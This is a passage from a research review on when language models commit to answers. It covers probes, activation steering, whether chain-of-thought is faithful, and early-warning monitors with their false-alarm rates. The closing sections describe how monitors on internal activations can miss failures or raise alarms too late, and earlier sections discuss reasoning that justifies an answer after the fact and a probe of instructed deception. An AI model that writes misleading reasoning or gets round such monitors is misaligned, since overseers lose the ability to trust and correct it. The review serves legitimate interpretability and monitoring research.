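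Random labels work best as a control when they preserve the shortcut that a probe might be using. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied states from a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. Some of the copied states led to the correct answer, and a probe had to predict which ones. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones, so position alone explains little of the result.

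Facts about the prompt can also predict a choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that when the system's instructions conflicted with the user's, a probe predicted which ones Llama-3.1-8B would follow with 97% accuracy. A baseline that used only descriptive information about each prompt was right 80% of the time.

Shuffling can reveal problems with the labels too. When Han and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter relative of R1 on lettered questions, a probe trained on shuffled next-option labels was right 42.6% of the time, though chance should have been 33.3%. Models tend to discuss the options in order, which makes the next letter partly predictable from the others. The probe trained on the real labels scored 79.4%, but they did not count this result as evidence because the control had failed.

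### A model whose final answer was easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B. They ran the model in thinking mode on 467 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trained attention probes like those of Boppana and colleagues, which take every token so far as input. One probe predicted the next option letter the model would mention within 64 tokens, and the other predicted its final choice. They compared the probes only at positions where these two letters differed.

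At layer 22, the next-letter probe was 23 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the final-answer probe was 63 points more accurate. The final-answer probe had a 40-point advantage even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted Qwen's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it is unlikely that the probe was solving the questions itself.

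The size of the difference between the two probes is hard to interpret because the final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter changes. Even the best single guess for each question would match the next letter only 58% of the time.

The type of question may explain the reversal, in which case neither result is a mistake. In the puzzles, a probe could not read the answer either at the end of the prompt or halfway through the reasoning, and Llama did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately. The model may therefore not have settled on an answer when it named its first wrong candidate. MMLU, however, mostly tests recall, so a model can often answer at once.

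But the experiments also differed in their probes, positions, prompts and use of thinking mode, and the type of probe could matter a lot. In a separate test on MMLU, a simple probe at the end of the prompt predicted the final answer 26.6% of the time, about chance, even though it recovered an answer planted at a tenth of full strength 88% of the time.

To separate these factors, the researchers tried to test both models on both sets of questions with the same method. On the puzzles, the attention probes for the next name failed to train. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their training error. For Qwen3-8B, one of the three training runs at each layer ended with a higher error than it began with. The researchers reported no accuracies for either model. The failure to train isn't evidence that the information is missing, and a simpler probe had already found the next name 97% of the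 time in Qwen3.5-4B's puzzle reasoning, though with thinking mode off and only at selected positions.

Qwen3.5-4B did produce results on MMLU, under rules the researchers relaxed after a training check failed. At layer 19, the final-answer probe had the larger advantage, by 36 points. The same model showed both patterns, so a difference between models is probably not the main cause. We still don't know how much the questions and the method each contribute.

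### What swapping, steering and removal can show

Probes find associations, so to learn whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that even a successful change shows only that altering this part of the model alters its output under the tested conditions. It does not show that the model normally produces the output this way.

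| Test | What a clear effect supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping in a state from elsewhere | The new state is enough to change the outcome | The effect may use a route that is normally inactive |
| Steering (adding a direction) | Moving the state this way can change the outcome | The model may not normally vary in this direction |
| Removing a direction | The model was relying on it for this output | Other parts of the state may contain the same information |
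| Skipping layers | Those layers affect the outcome | Later layers receive input that they never normally see |

**Swapping.** In 397 puzzle runs, Han and colleagues replaced the layer-20 state from just before Qwen3.5-4B named one candidate with the state from just before it named another. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement was a state from a random position and 0.3% when it was random noise of the same size. The final answer changed in 0.5% of runs with a swap and 0.3% of runs without one.

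The swap shows that the state strongly influences the next word, as a state so close to that word almost inevitably would. It is weaker evidence about the final answer, because all the earlier states were still in place and the model could draw on the puzzle text again and correct its answer afterwards. The researchers had also not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

The direction of a swap also affects what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a state from a run that shows some behaviour into a run without it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original state is necessary. The two tests can disagree when a model has backup components. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically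 that if several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, swapping any one of them can flip it even though removing any one has no effect.

A swap can also give the expected answer for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how changing part of a state can activate a direction that doesn't normally differ between the two prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push states outside their natural range.

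Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal prompt in the tests, so they knew that any intervention that relied on these pathways was misleading. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of how unusual a state is did worse than chance at detecting these interventions, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46. A better check was to restrict the activity in later layers to its normal range and see whether the answer stayed the same, but this became unreliable when every individual neuron stayed within its usual range.

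It is unclear how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task when they were found with a search method designed to avoid the model's usual pathway.

Han and colleagues also tried to steer the model by pushing its state in the direction their probe associated with a different candidate. They first checked the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, where steering should have had an effect if it worked. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the rest of the experiment.

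A probe's direction may be a poor choice for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models. The range started with the difference between the model's average states for two groups, such as positive and negative reviews. Directions further along the range gave less weight to features that vary a lot within each group, which usually makes a better probe. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was.

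Zhang and colleagues steered the model along their readout's direction and the verdicts stayed the same, but the model could still have been using the preference that the readout detected. Cox and colleagues changed many answers by steering along the difference between averages.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma 2 9B will reply "True" or "False" when instructed to deceive. They split the model's state into many small features. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output depended on changed up to 27% of the replies. Removing the same number of features that only the probe depended on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still replied with a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it.

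Across 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False". The removed features therefore seem to have biased the model towards "True", and removing them did not make it more honest.

Removing a direction can also leave part of the information behind. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that removing one direction strongly affected which language a model wrote in, at least in some settings, but did not completely erase the language from the model's state. A model can therefore use one direction while also storing the information elsewhere.

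### Choosing between two documents

Assefa and Cho (2026) give a good example of steering with proper controls in *Hidden Commitment*. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a question and two documents with conflicting answers. In one case, the documents gave 1922 and 1985 as the year Ireland gained independence. The model often chose one answer without mentioning the other. Even when told to point out any disagreement, it did so in only 529 of 1,500 responses (35%).

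The researchers averaged the model's states separately for answers drawn from each document, then took the difference between the averages. At layer 13, this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994. It worked just as well when they reversed the order of the documents, so it was not just detecting which document came first.

They then steered Qwen on 100 new questions, each with the documents in both orders:

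| Steering | Answers from document 2 |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Towards document 2 | 74.7% |
| Towards document 1 | 32.2% |
| Random direction | 51.0–52.3% |

Steering towards document 2 changed 41 answers as intended and one the opposite way. Steering towards document 1 changed 35 as intended and one the opposite way. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B. Steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction, but 27 of those 28 changes were as intended.

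This is strong evidence that the direction influences which document Qwen answers from, but little evidence of when Qwen chooses. The readout worked best when averaged over the words of the answer and was much weaker at the end of the prompt. The steering covered both the end of the prompt and the tokens around the answer, so it may have worked mostly by changing the next words. Steering only the end of the prompt would be a better test of an early choice.

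### Can later layers reverse a choice?

Jacopin (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, that small models commit to an answer partway through their layers and that nothing later corrects it, a pattern Jacopin calls "prolepsis". The study builds on work at Anthropic, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme at the line break, before writing the line that ends with it.

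Jacopin tested this in Gemma 2 2B using a tool that splits the model's activity into features, some of which correspond to words or rhyming sounds. One prompt was a poem with a line ending in "about", cut off before the last word of the next line. Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" rhymes and added the one for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, while doing it at any other token had no effect.

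The effect was strongest at the last token in 95 of 136 combinations of poem and rhyme (70%). With more specific features, it was strongest there in 164 of 264 (62%), and in Llama 3.2 1B in 36 of 44 (82%). However, most of the effects were tiny. The added word reached a probability of 10% in only 9 of the 136 combinations and 16 of the 264.

A July 2026 correction changes what these results mean. Jacopin originally described the last token as the same kind of planning site that Anthropic found, but later experiments showed that adding features at the line break has no effect in these models. In the example, the word after the last token is the rhyme, so the experiment, like Han and colleagues' swap, shows control over the next word and not a plan made several words earlier.

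**Skipping layers.** Jacopin also skipped groups of Gemma's 26 layers (numbered from 0) and counted how many of ten couplets rhymed:

| Layers skipped | Couplets that rhymed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| 5–9 | 7 of 10 |
| 24–25 | 8 of 10 |
| 22–25 | 0 of 10 |

Jacopin concludes that layers 22–25 are necessary for commitment. But the normal model produced only two rhymes. If skipping these layers made no difference, both rhymes would come from the normal model about 24% of the time. The contrast between 8 and 0 in the last two rows is much less likely to be due to chance, and suggests that layers 22 and 23 contribute to rhyming. It doesn't show that later layers can't reverse the choice.

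Jacopin tested factual questions using 89 pairs of prompts with different subjects and answers. Replacing the states at a subject's name in the first four layers of Llama 3.2 1B changed the prediction in 134 of 596 attempts (22.5%), while replacing them in the last four layers changed none. Jacopin takes this to mean that the answer is irrevocable by layer 12. But the model may by then have copied what it needs from the subject's name to the last token, where it makes its prediction. Replacing the states at the last token would test this.

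**Trying to correct the choice.** In the most direct test, Jacopin first made Gemma favour "around", then added the feature for "back" at layers 23–25, with up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose from 46% to 51%, and "back" stayed below 0.01%. The test used only one prompt, and the feature for "around" remained active in those same layers, so the correction had to overcome a continuing intervention. Jacopin also did not check whether adding the feature for "back" at those layers alone could make the model choose "back".

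Jacopin acknowledges that the result could reflect a general tendency of transformers to preserve a strong preference from layer to layer. The experiments show that some interventions fail after a certain depth, which doesn't establish that the preference is irreversible from then on.

### A procedure for judging reliability

These problems suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to report when a model commits to an answer.

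1. **Fix the criterion in advance.** Choose the readout, layer, threshold and any minimum duration on one set of questions, then apply them unchanged to another. Also decide what counts as the first mention of the answer, since the lead depends on it.

2. **Check that the readout works.** Confirm that every probe's error falls during training, and plant answer signals of several strengths to find the weakest one it can detect. If either check fails, report that the measurement failed, not that the model had no preference.

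3. **Compare it with simpler explanations.** Train one probe on shuffled labels, another to predict only from position, and a third to predict the next candidate the model will name. Have a separate model predict the answer from the text alone. The readout should beat all of these at the same positions, with the correct chance level for each.

4. **Vary one choice at a time.** Reword the prompt and the answers, and try another lens, nearby layers, and higher and lower thresholds. Train each probe with several random seeds, because a confidence interval over questions does not include differences between training runs. In Qwen3.5-4B at layer 27, two of Han and colleagues' three seeds favoured the final answer by 32 and 35 points, while the other favoured the next letter by 35 points because one of its probes had trained badly. An average would have hidden this.

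5. **Report the spread of commitment points.** Suppose a response has a commitment point at token 300 and first states the answer at token 400, a lead of 100 tokens. If a reasonable change of wording moves the commitment point to token 390, the lead is only 10. The range across such changes should appear next to the average lead, along with the share of responses that never meet the criterion.

6. **Count later reversals.** Suppose a rule signals commitment in 180 of 200 responses, and 27 of those end with a different answer. The reversal rate is then 15%. A rule based on the last change of preference always has a reversal rate of zero, because it uses the whole response to find that change. For such a rule, let the model continue several times from the commitment point with random sampling, and count how often it reaches a different answer.

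7. **Intervene before claiming that the preference controls the answer.** Include a random change of the same size and a case where the intervention is known to work. Measure the next word and the final answer separately, and decide beforehand how large an effect on each would matter.

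## What early commitment says about written reasoning

When researchers find that a model settles on its answer early, they often conclude that much of its written reasoning is unfaithful. The worry about faithfulness is older than these measurements. Among the earlier work that Han and colleagues cite, Ye and Durrett found in 2022 that the explanations models give when prompted with a few examples are unreliable. In 2023, Turpin's group found that models can give plausible reasons that omit what drove the answer, and Lanham's group found that answers depend on the written reasoning to different degrees in different models and tasks. The argument from timing has four premises:

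1. Partway through its chain of thought, the model settles on its eventual answer.
2. It goes on writing as if the question were still open.
3. The later text has no effect on the answer.
4. Text that reads like deliberation but has no effect gives a false account of how the model reached its answer.

If all four are true, the text after the commitment point is unfaithful. The text before it may still have produced the answer.

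### Answers that settle late

Whether a model settles early depends on the task and on the criterion for settling, and a probe meant to detect a decision can instead detect the next word. Dalton found that Olmo-3 committed late after each of three successive training stages: fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each version of the model read addition reasoning written by every version. After 80% of the reasoning, no more than 44.4% of runs in any combination of reader and writer had reached a correct answer that stayed correct. At the end, the share ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%.

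The written reasoning could also override an answer that the model had from the start. On 100 shorter additions, the earliest version was right 99% of the time without reasoning, and the latest 98%. For ten of these problems, the earliest version had written reasoning that led to a wrong sum, although both versions could answer correctly without it. When given this reasoning, the earliest version gave the wrong sum all ten times and the latest version seven times. The reasoning changed these answers, though the versions may simply have copied a wrong total from it.

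Okcu and colleagues studied a maze-playing agent that typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, after changing its preferred move 6.0 times on average. To test whether the text influenced these preferences, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The agent then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally chosen for the prompt. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the reasoning.

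They also asked whether reasoning helps the agent use information it already has. Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. From its moves, the researchers inferred a value $g$ for each situation it could reach. The belief–action gap is the value lost by choosing move $a$ instead of the best move under those beliefs:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\left[g(s_{a'})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[g(s_a)\right]$$

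Here $s_a$ is the situation that follows move $a$, and the average is over the situations the agent might currently be in. Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the decoded beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a sharper picture of the maze. In three failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, then chose that direction anyway.

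The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning. The values from before reasoning predicted 29.2% of moves in new situations, barely better than guessing among four options, while those from after reasoning predicted 45.2%. Part of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from a better fit.

### Comparing the state with the text at each step

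*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, from May 2026, tests whether the text lags behind the model's state. It covers nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems, and its method has four steps:

1. Split the chain of thought into reasoning steps.
2. After each step, use the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token. If it is above 0.3, count the model as committed.
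3. Check whether the text so far contains the correct answer.
4. Calculate how often the two results agree, whether both are "yes" or both are "no".

Suppose a response has ten steps. The lens reading passes 0.3 at step 3, and the text first contains the answer at step 7. The two results disagree at steps 3 to 6, so they agree on 60% of the steps.

Across all models and problem sets, the lens and the text agreed 61.9% of the time on average. They would agree about two-thirds of the time if each switched from "no" to "yes" once, at unrelated random points, so the average is not evidence that the text keeps pace with the model's internal state. Agreement ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% and depended more on the problems than on the model.

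A disagreement between the text and the lens can mean that the model decided early, but it also occurs when the text contains the correct answer and the lens gives it a low probability. This can happen when the model has mentioned an option without choosing it. On MMLU-Pro, the answer generally appeared in the text before it appeared in the lens output.

The study classes 58.0% of the mismatches as "confabulated", meaning that the lens and the text disagree and the probability of the answer changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. The rule doesn't require a high probability, so a step can qualify even if the lens has never favoured the answer. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses where the lens had not settled on the answer at least two steps before the text stated it, so most did not follow a clearly early commitment.

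The researchers examined 1,704 confabulated steps and found that the committed answer never changed during them. They argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. However, a failed check would likely have shifted the probability by more than 0.02, and the step would then not have counted as confabulated. Because the definition selects steps where little changed, this result cannot distinguish empty text from a successful check.

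The study compares three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. This training left agreement almost unchanged in the 7-billion-parameter model (−0.5 percentage points), raised it by 5.6 points at 14 billion, and lowered it by 10.6 points at 32 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion comes from one problem set, MMLU-Pro. Without it, the drop is 1.2 points.

The mix of mismatch types changed more clearly in the largest model. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of the total, while confident contradictions between the lens and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. MMLU-Pro may account for part of this change too.

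Within a forward pass, the answer's probability often rose sharply in the late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the increase usually came in the last 13% of the layers. The study measured probabilities rather than log-odds, so a steady accumulation of evidence could look like a late jump.

To test whether the model uses what the lens detected, the researchers removed the answer token's direction from the state and had the model generate a new response. The table shows how often this turned a correct answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. ProsQA puzzles require finding a route through a network. Each figure comes from 20 problems.

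| Depth | ProsQA | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 75% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 86% | 55% | 10% | 10% |
| 97% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The late peak on ProsQA did not appear on the maths problems, so these results don't identify a general decision layer. They may also exaggerate the signal's importance. A strength of 1 removes the direction completely, and higher strengths push the state away from the answer. The reported results use whichever strength, up to 10, changed the answer's probability most. Some of the resulting text was just repeated fragments of a word, so a changed answer did not always reflect a changed decision.

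### Does the later text affect the answer?

In another test, the researchers replaced one confabulated step with unrelated text from another response. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby step or a random one. The confabulated steps affected accuracy less than the other steps did, though no single step affected it much.

Reasoning can be important even if the model can do without any single step. Dalton prevented Olmo-3 from attending to selected lines of its addition reasoning. Hiding the line where the model applied a carry changed the relevant digit only slightly more often than hiding a random line. When Dalton also hid the line before it, which usually stated the same carry, the latest version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding a random pair of lines lowered it to 78.6%. The model could apparently recover the carry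 from either line, so a test that altered only one line would miss that line's importance.

The May 2026 study also cut off responses at a confabulated step and forced an answer. These answers were correct 7.8 percentage points more often than answers forced at a random step. But the researchers had chosen the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so we would expect better answers there. The advantage over answers forced one or two steps away was 2.8 points. There was no advantage on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond, where the paper suggests that the cut removed useful computation.

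Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that an answer forced now would be correct, $\pi_t$, which they call the "commitment". The other is the probability that the eventual answer will be correct, $\Phi_t$, which they call the "verdict". Their "commitment" can be low even if the model has firmly settled on an answer, because that answer may be wrong. The expected gain in accuracy from stopping is

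$$\pi_t - \Phi_t$$

Imagine two groups of 100 unfinished responses:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct if stopped now | 75 | 25 |
| Correct answers lost by continuing | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong answers repaired by continuing | 5 | 30 |
| Correct at the end | 50 | 50 |

Stopping adds 25 correct answers in group A and loses 25 in group B, but a perfect forecast of the final result gives 50% for both groups.

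A probe that accurately predicts a model's final answer already takes into account what the model is likely to write next. It might assign 90% probability to an answer from the start because the model reliably works out problems of this kind, and that probability may stay flat even when the model needs the later text to reach the answer. A flat reading is therefore not evidence that the remaining text does nothing.

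Zhou and colleagues took 379 points in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model related to R1 where a forced answer was correct, and let the model continue reasoning four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. Because every forced answer was already correct, further reasoning could not have raised accuracy in this test.

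To look for benefits of longer reasoning, they followed responses that were still unfinished after 2,048 tokens. Over the next 2,048 tokens, the accuracy of these responses' forced answers rose by 8.5 points, and by 20.0 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy among whichever responses were still unfinished at each point fell over the same range, but the model tends to finish easier problems first, so this decline does not mean that longer reasoning made individual answers worse.

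Later reasoning that normally leaves an answer unchanged can also correct an error. At 90 of the points where the forced answer was correct, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice a mistake and switch to a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterward were correct only 32.2% of the time, but when the researchers let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction (94.4%).

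### A check, an explanation or a justification

Even if the later text did not change the answer, the timing of the commitment would not show what that text was for. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a model had to find which of several students had the highest average speed. From the first step, the lens gave the correct answer, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97. The model then calculated five students' speeds correctly and named Evelyn. With the same timing, it could have been checking a first impression, showing the reader how to get the answer, or justifying a choice it had made for some other reason.

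*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90% of the reflections in models' reasoning confirmed an answer the model had already given. Typically, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. A reflection that confirms an answer can still be a genuine check, just as an accountant who rechecks 100 totals and finds two mistakes has still checked the other 98. However, the models reflected more on easier problems, which is a poor use of checking if mistakes are more common on hard ones.

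Written reasoning could be an explanation, for the reader, of an answer the model has already found internally. The explanation is faithful if its steps match those that produced the answer, even if the model writes them afterward. A valid proof with different steps could still help the reader, but it wouldn't show how the model reached the answer. The wording may also suggest more doubt than the model's internal state contains, since Scalena and colleagues found that sentences after the commitment boundary often began with hedging.

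*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares immediate answers with answers given after full reasoning, and finds that the reasoning often reproduces an initial mistake. The model might be justifying its first answer, but it might also have made the same mistake twice.

Reading the reasoning can reveal more than knowing when the model settled on its answer. In one of Jo's examples, Qwen3-8B reasoned carefully and consistently about whether to walk or drive to the car wash, but never worked out how the car would get there. It then recommended walking. The written reasoning did not support this answer, regardless of when the model chose it.

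In Jo's experiment, a 1,024-token limit initially made wrong recommendations look less common when the model reasoned first, because it cut off 31 responses before they reached an answer. The apparent benefit of reasoning disappeared with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

Experiments could help separate the three possibilities:

| Possible role of the later text | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
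| A check | After someone plants an error, the text identifies it and the model corrects its answer |
| A faithful explanation | Changing a reason that the text gives changes the answer accordingly |
| A justification made up afterwards | Changing a reason that the text omits changes the answer, while the stated reasons make no difference |

The repaired answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment support the first possibility, at least for the maths problems they tested. When Cox and colleagues steered models' answers, the models invented false premises, which looks more like justification, though steering may also have disrupted the reasoning. The fourth premise is therefore too broad, because a model can successfully check its answer, or accurately explain it afterwards, without changing the answer or misrepresenting how it was reached.

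### Reasoning for show and reasoning that does the work

The argument that much written reasoning is for show is based mainly on how much text follows the last change of answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports an average of 760 tokens after that point for Qwen3-4B. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the commitment boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They found that changing numbers in that text altered few answers.

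Neither result shows that the whole chain of thought is performative. Scalena and colleagues regard the reasoning before the boundary as meaningful, and they studied only responses where reasoning had helped. Boppana and colleagues found early preferences mostly on recall questions, and more gradual progress on graduate-level science questions. This pattern, Dalton's late commitments, and the improvement in Zhou and colleagues' unfinished responses all fit the view that models work out their answers to hard tasks in the written reasoning.

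Written reasoning can improve an answer for reasons other than what the text says. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, distinguishes three possible causes of the improvement: the content of the text, the model's internal states, and extra computation alone. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a chain of thought, which supports the extra computation explanation. Wang considers internal states the best default explanation, partly because researchers have improved reasoning by changing those states directly. Wang also accepts that the content of the text can cause the improvement when a task forces the model to use written intermediate results.

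These explanations can overlap. In the arithmetic that Kudo and colleagues studied, the model computed each value internally just before writing it, then used the written value in the next step. Written reasoning can therefore still matter when the model settles on a value a few tokens before writing it.

To show that later reasoning does not affect the answer, researchers would need to replace all of it, not just single steps, and find that the answers stay the same, even on hard problems. They should also find that the later text fails to repair planted errors. If the reasoning does help produce the answer, changing an intermediate result should change the final answer to match, and filler of the same length should not give the same benefit. The model's preference for an answer should also become stable only after it has written the results it needs.

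Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing for repairs when they inserted false corrections, but they placed them where the model's forced answer was already correct, rather than after a measured commitment point. Inserting them before and after that point, in both easy and hard problems, would show whether the model can still correct itself after it appears to have settled.

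## Using commitment signals for early warning

If a model can still change course after it appears to have settled on an answer, someone who notices in time could step in. Suppose a coding agent is choosing between backing up a database and deleting it. From token 200, a probe shows a strong preference for deleting, and the agent writes the delete command at token 700. A monitor could pause the agent or alert a person during those 500 tokens.

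Early warning works only if the alarm comes before the command, leaves enough time to respond, and rarely goes off when nothing is wrong. The alarm can also use only the information available at that moment, which rules out retrospective commitment points such as those of Zhang and colleagues. An online monitor has to use something like a threshold on the current log-odds, and some of its alarms will be for preferences the model later drops.

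A commitment point also doesn't show whether the model has settled on something bad. An agent that has committed to deleting a database, for example, may be doing what the user asked. Judging that requires a second signal, such as a list of forbidden actions or a classifier trained on harmful text. Most existing monitors try to predict the bad outcome directly, without first detecting commitment.

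### How many alarms are right

Bad outputs are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of outputs are bad, and that a monitor catches 80% of them but also raises an alarm on 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 outputs:

- 100 are bad, and 80 of these trigger an alarm.
- 9,900 are good, and 495 of these trigger an alarm.

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of outputs is bad, the monitor catches a share $d$ of them, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

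$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to 45%. Catching every bad output while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% would raise it to only 17%.

A high AUROC can hide this problem because it covers every possible threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks for monitors that use a model's internal activations. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the monitors detected only 64% and 72% of target cases. Raising the budget to 10% increased detection to 74% and 78%.

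### Detecting a loop and warning of one

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder it is to warn of a failure than to detect it. It studies repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. These loops suit the purpose because each begins at a specific token, called the onset.

Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, code, medical reasoning and instruction following. On the main test set, 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's got stuck in a loop.

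To find the onset, Claude Sonnet 5 read each response that had reached the limit and quoted the place where the repeated pattern first appeared. Human reviewers then checked all the test responses. They confirmed 97–99% of the loops but moved the onset in 8–26% of them. In ten of Apertus's 139 confirmed loops, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late. Placing the onset too late makes a monitor look better than it is, because an alarm raised after the loop has started can count as an early warning.

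The researchers trained linear probes to respond starting 256 tokens before the onset. They set each threshold as low as possible while keeping false alarms on separate validation data within a fixed budget. A healthy response counted as a false alarm if the probe crossed the threshold anywhere in it, so the budget accounted for repeated checks. The table shows the results with a budget of 5%.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
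|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for whole responses | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Loops that triggered an alarm at any point | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tokens flagged after the onset | 87% | 64% | 57% |
| Tokens flagged in the 256 before the onset | 19% | 9% | 3% |
| First alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| First alarm before the onset, random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

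The probes detected almost every loop, but on Mistral usually too late to prevent it. Even on Apertus, they gave about 76 early warnings for the 116 loops in the test set and raised about 200 false alarms on healthy responses, so only about a quarter of all the alarms were real warnings.

Early warning also required a fairly generous budget. With a 1% budget, the median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, by 38 tokens on Apertus, 250 on Llama and 300 on Mistral.

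AUROC did not reflect these differences because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever it occurs. A rule that flags the last token of any response that reaches the limit had an AUROC above 0.998 on every model, although it can never give a warning. In another test, the researchers either shuffled one probe's scores within each response or removed all but the highest. Neither change affected the AUROC, but 96% of first alarms came before the onset with shuffled scores, compared with 1% with only the highest.

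De Negri and colleagues point to a similar problem in medicine. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those it made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had begun to test for or treat an infection, its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

It is unclear what the probes respond to before a loop. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically began after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly be measuring response length. Training small additions to the layers below the probe more than doubled the share of tokens flagged just before a loop began. But it barely increased the share of loops with an early alarm, and many of the extra flags came long before the loop.

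The probes also gave fewer warnings on programming and medical prompts from sources not used in training. The share of detected loops with an early alarm fell from 59% to 20% on Llama and from 26% to 12% on Mistral. The false alarm rate fell too, to about 0.3%, so the old thresholds were probably too strict for the new prompts. Recalibrating them might recover some of the lost warnings.

### Forecasting harmful and wrong responses

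It is often unclear where a response becomes harmful, which makes it harder to tell whether an alarm came in time. One solution is to predict the outcome almost immediately. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states just after the first token of its response. The classifier predicts whether the finished response will be harmful, as judged unanimously by three other language models.

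On five benchmarks, the classifier's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, was 64–79 out of 100 for Llama-3.1-8B and 72–83 for Qwen3-8B. Some of these scores are based on very few harmful responses. The highest, 83.06 with an accuracy of 98.94%, is exactly what would result if only one of 94 responses were harmful and the classifier caught it but raised one false alarm. When the researchers trained the classifier on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, the average score fell to 42–59 for Llama and 59–72 for Qwen.

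The classifier used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 instead of one chosen to limit false alarms. It misclassified some sensitive questions that the model answered safely, so its predictions may partly reflect the question rather than the upcoming response.

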